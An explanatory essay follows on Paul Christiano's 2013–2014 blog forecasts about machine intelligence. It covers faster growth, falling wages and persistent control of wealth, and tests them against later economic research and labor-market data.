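# Paul Christiano's 2013–2014 Rational Altruist posts on the economic impact of machine intelligence

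## What did Christiano forecast in 2013 and 2014, and when exactly?

Paul Christiano researches AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. In 2013 and 2014 he was a graduate student in theoretical computer science at Berkeley and wrote a blog, Rational Altruist, mostly about how someone with a little money and time could do the most good. *A personal history of involvement with effective altruism*, by a reader of the discussion forum LessWrong, described him as a student who had "thought a great deal about rational altruism". According to Filan (2021), he finished his doctorate in 2017, ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI and then moved to the Alignment Research Center.

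Christiano set out most of his early thinking about AI and the economy in two posts. In *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (2014), he argued that the distribution of wealth shortly after human-level AI arrives may have very long-lasting consequences. Three months later, he published *Three impacts of machine intelligence* (2014), a short post with forecasts about growth, wages and control of the future.

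*Human-level AI* means machines that can do everything a human worker can do, and do it as well. *Gross world product*, or world output, is the total value of goods and services produced in the world in a year. Its *doubling time* is the number of years it takes to double. At 3.1% growth a year, that is about 23 years, and at ten times that rate it is about two and a half years. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI's effects on the world go from modest to overwhelming. In a *fast takeoff*, or local "foom", one project or system suddenly pulls far ahead of everyone else. Christiano did not use the word takeoff in "Three impacts". In 2018 he defined a *slow takeoff* as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. Even that would be far faster than any growth on record.

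### The forecasts and their conditions

Christiano opened "Three impacts" with the only probability he gave there. The rest of the post describes what AI would do, using words such as "likely" and "probably" instead of numbers.

| Forecast | Probability or date | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI arrives | More than 1 in 5, within his lifetime | No condition |
| Growth rates rise at least tenfold | "Likely"; no date | Once machines automate labor and research, until severe resource limits |
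| Some four-year periods bring more change than the last 200 years | "Likely"; no date | Same as above |
| Human wages fall, "probably very far", and most people do not work | The "most robust" of the three impacts; no date | By the time AI can do everything humans can |
| Human values are no longer alone in shaping the future | "More speculative"; no date | As machines take over decisions, unless people coordinate to prevent it |
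| None of these changes comes in a discrete jump | Jumps not "likely"; no date | On the way to human-level AI as well as after it |

Christiano got the four-year figure by projecting another speedup of the same size as one he had just described. He had written that the last 200 years saw more change than the 10,000 years before the common era, which is a compression by a factor of fifty. Going from 200 years to four is another factor of fifty, much larger than the tenfold rise in growth that he gave as a minimum.

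Christiano said his wage forecast described what would have happened by the time machines could do every human job, not "what will happen soon". But he also expected wages to start falling, "probably unequally", long before everyone became unemployable. That expectation and the claim about jumps both concern the years before human-level AI, so readers can check them against events before then.

He expected the first two impacts to make people better off on balance, and he doubted that governments would regulate strongly enough to stop them, since holding back growth would do living people great harm. He felt most strongly about the third, which he thought was probably harmful, easier to prevent, and more important in the long run.

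### Dating the post

Christiano published *Three impacts of machine intelligence* in 2014, probably on 23 August. The Effective Altruism Forum and the Centre for Effective Altruism's own copy both date it 23 August 2013. But the section on wages mentions that "Humans Need Not Apply", a video about automation and jobs, had "been making the rounds recently", and that video came out in August 2014. Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography dates the post 23 August 2014. A copy of the Rational Altruist front page, which runs from newest to oldest, also lists it above the capital accumulation post of 14 May 2014. Most likely, someone copied the day and month correctly but got the year wrong.

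The opening probability also differs between versions. The blog post and the Centre's copy both give "more than a 1-in-5 chance". In a later version on Medium, which the philanthropy site Giving Compass excerpted, Christiano wrote "more than a 1-in-4 chance". Giving Compass printed no date for the change, so we can say only that he raised the figure some time after August 2014. Both figures are lower bounds, so they are compatible, but by the time of the revision he had become somewhat more confident, or more willing to say so.

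### The argument with Yudkowsky in June 2013

By the corrected year, "Three impacts" appeared fourteen months after a LessWrong thread in which Christiano had already rejected a sudden takeoff. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, began the thread on 12 June 2013 with *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (Yudkowsky, 2013), which asked whether the world would be safer if its economy grew more slowly. "FAI" stands for Friendly AI, an AI whose goals are good for humanity.

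Yudkowsky saw the future as a race between friendly and unfriendly AI. He thought safety research needs a long chain of insights, each building on the last, so adding people does little to speed it up. Ordinary AI research, in his view, is easier to divide among many teams and gains more from computing power. He concluded that faster growth favors unfriendly AI and leaves less time to prevent it. Wei Dai, another regular on the forum, illustrated the worry with invented numbers. If unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and the world now does 10 units a year, a stagnant economy leaves 100 years in which something might change for the better. If the economy and the research both grow by 5% a year, that falls to about 35 years.

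Christiano answered that the argument needed too many things to be true together:

1. Whether AI turns out friendly or unfriendly matters more for the future than anything else.
2. AI comes quite soon, and the relevant work has already begun.
3. The outcome depends mainly on having a theory of how an AI can keep its goals stable.
4. The main difficulty of that theory, compared with work on unfriendly AI, is the length of the chain of insights.
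5. An extra 1% of economic activity this year noticeably changes how far AI researchers work in parallel.

Christiano saw no way to defend a probability above one half for any of these five claims, and he put the probability of all five together below 1%. Yudkowsky replied that one can make any event look improbable, including the moon landing, by listing steps that allegedly had to happen and ignoring other routes to the same result. He also thought several of the steps were much more likely than Christiano did, and more likely still once the earlier ones held. This is a fair objection to the 1% figure, but a weaker one to Christiano's other complaint, that the harm from growth would be small even if all five claims were true.

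Christiano also argued that growth is beneficial because people mostly push for things they want, such as better education, government and science, and a richer world does more of all of them. He added that wars and accidents do not speed up as much as the economy does, so a faster-growing world goes through fewer of them before reaching any given technology. Yudkowsky asked whether this came down to disbelief in local foom. Christiano answered that he gave a very fast foom only "a pretty small probability", and that if one did come, people with more schooling and better habits of debate would still be more likely to cope with it. For example, somebody deciding whether to run a dangerous system would be more likely to choose delay. Yudkowsky was unpersuaded and wrote that projections like these did not sound much like the history books, where "jaw-dropping stupidity" plays a much larger part.

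Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about the direction of the effect. In *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, a reply to Yudkowsky, Katja Grace argued that growth makes work in a given field less parallel. Yudkowsky guessed that Christiano would disagree with her, but Christiano agreed. He reasoned that growth increases the work done per person but not the number of people working, so each researcher does a larger share of the project. If long chains of insight suffer when divided among many people, growth would then help safety research a little.

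Christiano had already expressed doubts about a sudden takeoff in this thread, before he wrote "Three impacts". The doubts are probably older still, because Yudkowsky wrote in the thread of "a known persistent disagreement on local FOOM" between them. The 2014 post covers more than the thread did. Someone can doubt that one project will leap ahead and still think that the whole economy might change abruptly. In August 2014 Christiano considered both unlikely, and described growth, wages and control of resources as changing gradually. He and Yudkowsky were still arguing about takeoff in 2021, after the blog had ended, when Yudkowsky went through Christiano's 2018 essay on the subject and commented as he read.

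### Debts to Hanson and Shulman

Christiano did not present the three impacts as his own discoveries. He wrote that the first two "feature prominently" in economist Robin Hanson's work on an economy of human emulations, computer simulations of particular human brains. He also wrote that he had picked up many of the supporting points from Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk and long-run philanthropy, and that most of them were "much older" still.

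Christiano clearly drew on Hanson's work. Years before the blog existed, Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* modeled an economy in which machines can either complement human workers or replace them. While computers do few jobs, wages rise with output. Once computers do most jobs, wages can fall as fast as computer prices, unless people place a special value on service by humans. With one set of deliberately conservative numbers, annual growth rises from 4.3% to 45%. Hanson compared workers to horses, which worked alongside carriages until cars replaced them, and Christiano used the same comparison in 2014.

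Hanson also held a version of the continuous view. In his simplest model, machines become able to do every human job at once. He thought this was unrealistic, so he added a range of jobs that computers take over one by one as they get cheaper, with "no special date" on which anyone invents machine intelligence. Christiano's third impact draws less on this paper, which is about wages, population and growth. Shulman's contribution is harder to identify because Christiano did not say which points came from him. In the LessWrong thread, when the two sides had stopped making progress, Luke Muehlhauser wished they had time for a full collaboration on the question with Shulman as moderator, which suggests that Shulman was well regarded.

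### Was faster growth a good thing?

Christiano had been writing about the value of growth for weeks before he encountered Yudkowsky's question. On 7 May 2013, Christiano (2013) asked in *The value of prosperity* what would follow if everyone's real income rose by 1%. The gain is that everything people pay for happens sooner. He weighed this against harmful by-products such as industrial accidents, but did not settle how large the net effect would be. On 26 May, Christiano (2013) sounded more enthusiastic in *Contributing to tech progress*. Supporting technology might be "one of the most efficient ways to make the world richer", and a philanthropist could do it by backing companies, subsidizing research or offering prizes. He warned that he had little quantitative evidence, that new money in one field may simply draw researchers away from another, and that the easiest problems are solved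 first. In July, Christiano (2013) defended the idea in *Altruism and profit* against people who told him that markets already pay for innovation.

In *On progress and prosperity*, posted on 15 October 2014, Christiano (2014) appeared to take the other side. He accepted that progress has made life better for centuries but denied that more of it must therefore be very valuable, at least for anyone who cares about the distant future. Borrowing a calculation from Hanson, he argued that growth has to level off, because if it continued at 1% of its present rate for 1% of the sun's remaining life, each atom in the galaxy would have to be worth about 10<sup>140</sup> times as much as all of modern society. People living after growth levels off will be equally rich whether that happens early or late. Replacing the world of 1800 with that of 1900, he wrote, would make the nineteenth century more pleasant,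 but afterwards the same things would happen a hundred years sooner. Faster technology helps people cope with dangers, but it also brings on those dangers, most of which are man-made, at almost the same rate.

He therefore considered *differential* progress, meaning faster progress in helpful kinds of knowledge relative to harmful kinds, about ten times as important as progress in general. This meant that understanding where AI was going probably mattered more than speeding it up, although he still called faster AI progress "a huge boon for this generation's welfare".

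This was less of a reversal than it looks. The May post was about making the world richer, and in October he still held that society underestimates how much growth benefits living people and their grandchildren. Christiano (2013) had also already expressed doubt about the long run in *How useful is "Progress"?*, arguing that faster progress only gets people to the same destination sooner. He probably wrote that post before the May one, since it doesn't appear on the copy of the blog's front page, which goes back to "Contributing to tech progress".

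Christiano gave less weight to the indirect benefits in October 2014 than he had in the argument with Yudkowsky. In June 2013 he had said there were general reasons to think that growth helps the good outcomes more than the bad ones. By October 2014 he thought it was an interesting but speculative idea that faster progress makes a society better at handling its problems. Replying to comments on the October post, he reasoned that an extra year of progress is worth as much as avoiding one year's risk of destruction by natural causes, because man-made dangers arrive earlier along with everything else. He put that risk, counting asteroids, volcanoes and hostile aliens together, below 0.01% a year.

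He remained unsure whether faster progress in AI in particular would be good. Open Philanthropy (2015), a funder then looking into AI risk, wrote in notes of a conversation with him that he thought faster progress might leave society less prepared for advanced AI, but that advanced AI might also help against other threats to human survival. He was highly uncertain which effect was larger.

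## Why did he expect growth to speed up tenfold, and does the argument hold?

In "Three impacts", Christiano gave three reasons to expect growth at least ten times faster than today's. Machines could take over research, they could replace workers in production, and growth had already sped up many times over the past ten thousand years. He presented these as separate reasons, but the historical one depends on the other two, because world growth stopped accelerating around 1960 and probably won't accelerate again without something like automated labor.

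### Machines doing the research

Christiano began with what he called a stereotyped story. In it, a year of human research halves the cost of doing some task by computer, and AI then takes over the research on the same budget. Research is now one of the tasks that computers do at half the cost, so the budget buys twice as much of it and the next halving takes six months. Later halvings take three months, then one and a half, and so on. All the AI's halvings fit into 12 months, or 24 counting the human year, at which point progress would be infinitely fast.

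He thought reality was "very unlikely to be so simple", partly because improvements get harder to find. If each halving needs *f* times as much research as the one before, and the budget still buys twice as much research each time, then each halving takes *f*/2 times as long as the last.

| *f* | Length of the first four halvings, in months | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | Infinite progress after 24 months |
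| 1.5 | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 | Infinite progress after 48 months |
| 2 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Steady progress |
| 2.5 | 12, 15, 18.8, 23.4 | Progress slows down |

Christiano could therefore accept research getting harder, but he needed *f* to stay below 2 until machines were far beyond human level. He called this "a pretty solid prediction" and said it could fill a post of its own, but he gave no argument for it. He also warned that research could be "cheap" without being "fast". Twice as many AI researchers can't necessarily finish an experiment in half the time.

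Both points are open to question. Chan et al. (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that keeping up the same rate of progress in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development has taken far more researchers over time. Researchers also duplicate each other's work and need computing power for their experiments.

AI software has improved faster than in Christiano's example. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that the computation needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an early language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, halving about every nine months. But AI companies achieved this with growing staffs and computing budgets, so we can't infer the size of *f* from the speed alone.

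*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimated how many times the efficiency of AI doubles when the total amount of research doubles, a measure very close to *f*. A result above 1 corresponds to an *f* below 2. The estimate was 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52), which makes *f* about 1.9 (1.3 to 4.7) if one ignores duplicated work. Tadepalli added a second condition, that AI must take over the remaining human research tasks quickly enough, and found that progress kept accelerating by itself in 49% of simulations. Only the efficiency condition applies to Christiano's example, because it starts when AI already does all the research. Even so, his "pretty solid prediction" looks closer to even odds, at least for software. Tadepalli also left out the computing power that training and experiments need, which could slow progress further.

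Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI progress is already feeding on itself. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many AI tests, and calculated that for that to be true, each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared was 9%, and rising. Christiano's forecast was about a time when machines can do the whole job, so this result doesn't count against it.

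### Robots building robots

Christiano's argument about replacing workers does not require new technology. Today, a country that doubles its factories without doubling its workforce soon has machines that nobody is free to run. If machines can also do the work, growth no longer depends on people having and raising children. The economy can grow as fast as robots can build more robots, until it runs short of resources. Hanson's model, with its jump to 45% growth, relied on the same mechanism.

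Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, considered an economy that spends its savings on AI workers and ordinary capital, with technology held fixed. Output grows by more than 30% a year if an AI that replaces one worker costs less than $150,000 × *s*<sup>10/7</sup>, where *s* is the share of output that people save. They put the cost at about $15,000, using a common estimate of how much computation the human brain does. A savings rate of 20%, which is normal for a Western country, would then be enough. If the brain does ten times as much computation, the cost rises to $150,000 and people would have to save everything they produce. Chip prices were halving about every two and a half years, which would bring the cost back down to $15,000 in roughly eight years. The calculation leaves out the robots' bodies, and industrial robots cost around $100,000 each.

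Robots alone would make growth fast but steady, since doubling both workers and factories only doubles output. Research makes growth accelerate. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) illustrates this with an economy that starts with one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it doubles all four. Twice the inputs, used twice as well, give four times the output. The economy can now invest four times as much, so in the next generation it triples all four, and output rises ninefold, from 4 to 36.

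The two arguments are much stronger together. For the US economy as a whole, research seems to run into diminishing returns quickly. Erdil and Besiroglu used an estimate of 0.32 on roughly the same scale as Tadepalli's 1.07, which would make *f* almost 9. Automating research alone would then not keep growth accelerating. But if the economy can also build its own workers, the returns to workers and capital are added to the returns to research, and growth keeps accelerating if the sum exceeds 1. Workers and capital therefore only have to contribute more than 0.68. In theory they contribute 1, because a second copy of every factory and its workers should produce as much as the first.

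Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections, including regulation, shortages of land and energy, and slow automation, and found none of them decisive. They estimated that the world could increase its energy use about a thousandfold and its built-up land about a hundredfold. They also found that automating 90% of tasks could raise output a hundredfold, even if people still had to do the rest. That would mean growth of 58% a year if the increase took ten years, but less than 6% if it took eighty. They thought explosive growth this century was "about as likely as not" if AI can do nearly all human work. Christiano attached the same condition but called faster growth "likely", so he was somewhat more confident than they were.

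### The historical record

Christiano based his historical argument on estimates of world output by the economist Bradford DeLong. Around ten thousand years ago, the world economy took more than 1,500 years to double. It took about 150 years in the seventeenth century and about 15 in the twentieth. Christiano wrote that, on average, the growth rate doubled each time the economy went through about 1.5 doublings.

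This is hyperbolic growth: the percentage growth rate rises as the economy gets larger. In symbols,

g = aY<sup>b</sup>

where g is the growth rate, Y is world output, and a and b are constants. If b is zero, growth is exponential, with the same percentage every year. If b is above zero, the curve reaches infinity after 1/(b × g) years, where g is the growth rate at the start.

Christiano's 1.5 doublings imply that b is about 2/3, since output has to rise by a factor of 2<sup>1/b</sup> for the growth rate to double. His graph ended with a doubling time of about 25 years, or growth of 2.8% a year. From there, the curve reaches infinity in about 54 years, or around 2068 if counted from 2014. Growth would have risen to about 3.6% by 2026, but actual growth has stayed closer to 3%. Christiano wrote that the next doubling of the growth rate would take 40 years "at the current rate". The formula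 gives 27 years because it accounts for growth speeding up along the way.

AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* covers the same data and gives a similar range. Each time the world economy doubles, the amount it adds per year rises by a factor of 2.8 to 3.4, compared with 2 under exponential growth. This implies that b is between 0.5 and 0.75, and that output would become infinite in 48 to 72 years, starting from 2.8% growth. The date depends heavily on which centuries one uses. AI Impacts found that data from the first five centuries CE put it between 1700 and 2000, while data from the next five put it around 2100.

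Christiano did not take any such date seriously. He doubted that extending the curve gave "particularly robust or even meaningful predictions", and accepted that the slower growth of recent decades might continue. His conclusion, which does not require b to be 2/3, was only that people shouldn't be surprised by much faster growth, since growth has sped up before.

### How good is the evidence from history?

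Roodman later fitted a more careful version of the curve that allows for random shocks such as plagues and wars. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020), he estimated b at 0.55 and got a median date of 2047 for infinite output. He took this as a sign that the world economy is unstable and did not expect output to become infinite.

The curve fits the last ten thousand years well overall but the last sixty poorly. With Roodman's estimates, the formula gives growth of about 7% for 2019, while his data show about 3%. The curve can also underestimate growth. When he fitted it only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulated histories, which suggests that the industrial revolution was more than an ordinary fluctuation.

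Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) was much more critical. He found "very little empirical support" for a long hyperbolic trend. Growth clearly rose around the industrial revolution, but that could have been a single transition between two different kinds of economy. He fitted population growth up to 1700 and got a b between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, so the data do not rule out plain exponential growth, but he considered most premodern figures extremely unreliable and thought the result meant little either way.

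Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether b equals 1, even though any b above zero eventually leads to infinity. He also complained that nobody could say how well either story fits without an explicit statistical model. He accepted that growth may have sped up in a few separate bursts, but he didn't find this reassuring, because Hanson had studied the past bursts and concluded that after the next one the economy might double in days or weeks.

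Christiano defended the trend with a simple calculation. Output seems to have grown about fivefold between the years 0 and 1700. If it had grown at that rate since 10,000 BCE, it would have risen about 13,000-fold by the year 0. In the population figures Roodman used, the rise is only about 42-fold, so growth must have sped up at some point before the industrial revolution. This is a good argument, but it depends heavily on the estimate for the year 0. Christiano noted that if output only doubled between 0 and 1700, the same calculation gives a much more believable 100-fold rise.

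He also said that the dispute hardly affected his forecast. His reading of history was "maybe, maybe not", which was enough to reject the assumption that the future will resemble the recent past. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* similarly calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth. Garfinkel's critique weakens a forecast of infinite output by 2047 much more than it weakens Christiano's advice not to be surprised.

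### What changed around 1960?

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. They chose the exact day as a joke. The date has now passed, and population had stopped following the curve long before. According to Roodman, population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

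Christiano later suggested an explanation in conversation. For most of history, better technology meant more food, more food meant more people, and more people had more ideas for better technology. Each round was faster than the last. Around 1650, technology in England began to improve faster than population could grow, so people became richer as well as more numerous. Eventually the loop broke because richer families started having fewer children, and the machines that money could still buy, such as tractors, couldn't invent new technology.

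Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) gives much the same account, but dates the break in the richest countries to about 1880. Growth there has been roughly constant since 1900. AI could restore the loop, because more output would buy more AI systems to do research, and they would produce more ideas.

This explanation both improves and weakens the historical argument. In 2014 Christiano suggested the slowdown might be a temporary departure from the trend, like earlier ones. If falling birth rates caused it, there is little reason to expect growth to accelerate again by itself. The old trend becomes relevant again only if machines can do what additional people used to do, which the other two arguments address. History is then evidence that the loop worked when its parts were in place, but we can't use it to predict when AI will replace the missing part.

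### Economists and bond investors

Most economists did not expect anything like this. Davidson describes a survey in which every expert thought it at least 90% likely that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. Their average forecast was 2.1%. But the survey did not mention advanced AI, and it showed the experts growth figures only for the twentieth century.

A reader of "Three impacts" raised a harder objection, that investors also seemed to disagree with Christiano. Interest rates on 30-year government bonds were low. If people expected to be far richer in a few decades, they would have less reason to save, and businesses would want to borrow more to build machines. Both would push rates up. On this argument, either the market was badly wrong or fast growth was not coming within 30 years.

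Christiano replied that market prices reflected a low probability of an AI boom, and that anyone who disagreed should bet against them. He was "personally short US 30-year debt", so he would profit if the bonds fell in price, though this was a very small part of his investments in an AI boom. He thought investors were bad at pricing such bonds because they wait decades to learn whether they were right, and betting against the price ties up their money in the meantime. The reader answered that most of the value of shares also lies far in the future, so by this reasoning the market couldn't price shares either. Christiano partly agreed. He trusted the market more to compare companies than to get the overall level of share prices right.

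Yields have since moved in his favor, but not steadily. The 30-year US yield was a little over 3% in August 2014, fell to about 1% in March 2020, and passed 5% in October 2023 and again in May 2025. Bond prices fall when yields rise, so someone who bet against a new 30-year bond at a yield of 2% and closed the bet at 5% would have gained almost half its price, before costs. Someone who made the bet in 2014 would have faced years of losses first.

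The rise is weak evidence for the growth forecast because it has more ordinary causes. Inflation surged after the pandemic, the Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero to above 5% and reduced its bond holdings, and the US government borrowed heavily. Yields on inflation-protected bonds are a better test because they leave out expected inflation. They also rose, from below zero in 2021 to above 2% in 2023, but they were still far lower than they would be if investors expected growth of 30% a year within the life of the bond.

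## Why did he expect wages to fall and control of resources to lock in?

A machine that does part of a job can make the worker more valuable. Suppose a bookkeeper has ten equally long tasks and software takes over nine of them. The bookkeeper can then spend the whole day on the tenth and handle ten times as many accounts, and may earn more if there are enough customers. Once software can also do the tenth task, the employer has no reason to pay the bookkeeper more than the software costs.

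In "Three impacts", Christiano expected different workers to reach that point at different times. Pay would fall for many while rising for those whose work still complemented machines, "a group that will shrink until it is eventually empty". He accepted that automation had not displaced people so far. He took this as some evidence about the near future, but not about a time when machines are better at everything. If things went well, people would then live mainly on income from machines they owned. In the capital accumulation post, he imagined wages "below subsistence". He considered this inevitable and, if managed well, desirable.

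He called this the most robust of his three forecasts, mainly because its condition is so strong. Even so, a machine that works as well as a person may cost more, and employers will keep the person until it doesn't. Wages could also rise until quite late. In their essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel point out that if some important goods and services still require human labor, demand for that labor could soar and workers' share of income could grow. Christiano's expectation that wages would start falling long before everyone became unemployable is therefore less secure than the forecast itself.

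### Fewer jobs for beginners

The best-known evidence on this concerns employment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records from ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could take over, and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

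Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones, mostly because firms hired fewer beginners rather than dismissing more of them. There was no comparable gap among older workers. Across all ages, employment rose by about 6%, and by about 4% even in the most exposed group, so there was no sign of economy-wide displacement.

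The results also fit Christiano's distinction between workers whom machines replace and workers whom they help. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at what people ask Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to do. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users mainly handed tasks to Claude. Employment of workers over 40 grew somewhat faster in occupations where users mainly worked with it.

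It is less clear that AI caused the decline. Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation halves the gap between the most and least exposed groups, from 18 percentage points to 9. A national survey shows a gap of only about 2 points up to 2024, compared with 13 in the payroll data. The end of the pandemic boom can't easily explain the decline, though, because exposed occupations had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic level by November 2022. On whether AI was responsible, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), which published the research, said that "we cannot yet answer that question definitively".

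### Slower pay growth is not falling pay

Christiano expected wages to fall, but the payroll data show little sign of this. Base pay changed similarly in jobs more and less exposed to AI, although the records leave out bonuses and company shares.

Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, found almost the reverse. In industries such as finance and information, they compared occupations near the top of the exposure scale with others near the bottom. By 2025, real median hourly pay in the exposed occupations had fallen 4.9% relative to the others, with no detectable change in employment. Starting pay had fallen 10.8% by 2026, and junior positions did worst.

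The two teams agree that exposed occupations have not lost jobs overall, but they disagree about starting pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no obvious link between exposure and what young recruits earn. They used salaries actually paid by ADP's customers, whereas Azar and colleagues used estimates of starting pay built partly from job advertisements, salary websites and visa applications. But ADP's customers are not typical of all US employers, so neither source settles the question.

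Both studies compare some workers with others. If pay rises by 6% in exposed jobs and by 11% elsewhere, exposed workers have lost about 5% in relative terms, though nobody earns less than before. Ahn and Carollo (2026) likewise found that AI's positive effect on nominal wage growth weakened markedly after language models arrived, which is slower growth rather than a fall in pay.

The college wage premium, the gap in pay between people with and without degrees, has the same limitation. It fell from 0.626 in 2022 to 0.575 in 2026, according to another paper by Azar and colleagues, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era*. These figures are probably differences in the logarithm of wages, the usual measure, which would mean graduates went from earning 87% more than other workers to 78% more. The economists linked about 28% of the fall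 to AI exposure but did not claim that AI caused it, and the blogger who posted the abstract doubted that it had.

The college wage premium had also stopped growing long before. The Minneapolis Fed's *What happened to the college wage premium?* reports that it doubled from 39% in 1980 to 79% in 2000 and then stagnated. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) makes the same point, and cites a finding that the premium grows from 27% at age 25 to 60% at age 55 because graduates enter jobs where experience raises pay more. If firms stop hiring beginners for those jobs, part of the effect on pay may take decades to appear.

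Pay in general may have stopped rising faster than inflation. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* that US compensation rose by 2.6% in the second quarter of 2026, which the economist Gregory Daco described as "flat to slight contraction" after inflation. But oil prices had pushed inflation up, and Daco thought the productivity gains behind high profits largely predated AI.

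Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, expected AI to slow wage growth and thought real wages could conceivably fall, because data centers employ few people and draw investment away from housing and factories, which employ many more. Wages could fall this way even if machines took over no one's job, so falling pay during an AI boom would not by itself confirm Christiano's argument.

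### The labor share

The *labor share* is the part of national income that workers receive as wages and benefits. The rest goes to owners of capital as profits, rent and interest. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, gives official figures of 66.2% for late 1960 and 53.7% for early 2026. According to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in November that the share had fallen to 52.8% in the second quarter, the lowest on record. Barr dated the start of the decline to 2001. It sped up after the pandemic and was particularly steep in the past year.

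The fall in labor's share of income fits the direction of Christiano's forecast, but AI probably doesn't explain most of it, because it began two decades before ChatGPT. In Liberty Street Economics' *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), New York Fed economists compared the latest decline with earlier recoveries and found nothing unusual about it, though they wrote before the second-quarter figure came out. Grossman and Oberfield (2021), in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, reviewed research attributing the decline to technology, trade with China, powerful firms, weak unions and an aging, better-educated workforce. Added together, the estimates would account for several times the actual decline.

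A falling labor share also does not mean that pay is falling. If output per hour doubles and hourly pay rises by half, with prices unchanged, the labor share falls by a quarter even though workers are much better off.

Ownership matters more if wages fall. Christiano hoped people would live on income from their machines, but EconoTimes reports that the poorer half of US households own about 2% of the country's wealth and the richest tenth own nearly three-quarters. In his post on capital accumulation, he had already asked how long such differences would last if labor no longer mattered.

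### A world where shares of wealth persist

Christiano began with a model that he admitted was "empirically untenable". In it, the world uses this year's resources to produce next year's, and whoever controls the present resources also controls what they produce. He preferred to say that values, including self-interest, control resources when someone uses the resources to further them. If everyone reinvested everything, the world would grow and everyone's share would stay the same. If some people spent part of their income, their shares would shrink until the most patient investors held nearly everything, and the distribution would hardly change after that.

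As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose one owner has 1% of all capital and reinvests the whole of a 5% return, while everyone else reinvests half. The owner's capital grows by 5% a year and theirs by 2.5%. The owner reaches parity, with as much as all the others combined, after *t* years, when

0.01 × 1.05<sup>t</sup> = 0.99 × 1.025<sup>t</sup>

This takes about 190 years. At returns of 50%, the growth rates are 50% and 25%, and it takes about 25 years. Someone who starts with 0.01% instead of 1% needs only about twice as long. Patience therefore matters more than the starting share. This complicates Christiano's conclusion, because the distribution of wealth when AI arrives persists only among owners who are about equally patient.

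Christiano gave four reasons why nothing like this happens today. Most of them hold because people are the world's most important resource and nobody can control the next generation.

| Why shares do not persist today | How AI could change this |
|---|---|
| Each generation has only loose control over what the next one values | Owners choose the values of the machines they build |
| An owner of 1% of capital earns only about 0.3% of world output, because most income goes to wages | The same owner has about 1% of the machine workers, and so earns 1% of labor income too |
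| Governments tax or confiscate large fortunes | Machines gain political representation, and those with the owner's values help protect the fortune |
| Owners die, and their successors want somewhat different things | A machine manager with exactly the owner's values can run the fortune indefinitely |

The 0.3% figure assumes that capital earns about 30% of all income, the middle of the 20% to 40% range that Trammell gives for rich countries. Christiano inferred that this owner's influence would decay, but that doesn't follow. If the world saves a quarter of its output, an owner who reinvests the full 0.3% provides 1.2% of new investment, and their share of the world's capital slowly grows.

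Taxes and heirs better explain why fortunes fade. Trammell adds that machines earn less when there are too few workers to run them, so returns have so far fallen and wages risen as the rich accumulated capital. Machines that can do the workers' jobs would end this check on inequality.

Christiano also considered whether accidents and luck would prevent owners from keeping what they produce. Losses that benefit nobody only slow growth. If wealth goes to lucky strangers instead, those strangers are also property in a world of machines, and someone who owns 1% of everything owns about 1% of them.

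### Taxes, votes and stable values

More than a decade later, Trammell and Patel similarly concluded that after full automation, nearly everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest at the time, or their heirs, especially those who saved most and invested for the long run. On the Gini scale, where 0 means equal incomes and 1 means that one person receives everything, US income inequality before redistribution is now 0.42. They suggested that it could settle at around 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same returns. The highest recorded figure for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

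They proposed a global, highly progressive tax on capital, which they considered essentially the only way to prevent this. In the illustration above, a tax that took half of the patient owner's returns and nothing from anyone else would hold that owner at 1% forever. Getting every country to agree is the harder problem, since owners can move their capital to wherever taxes are lowest.

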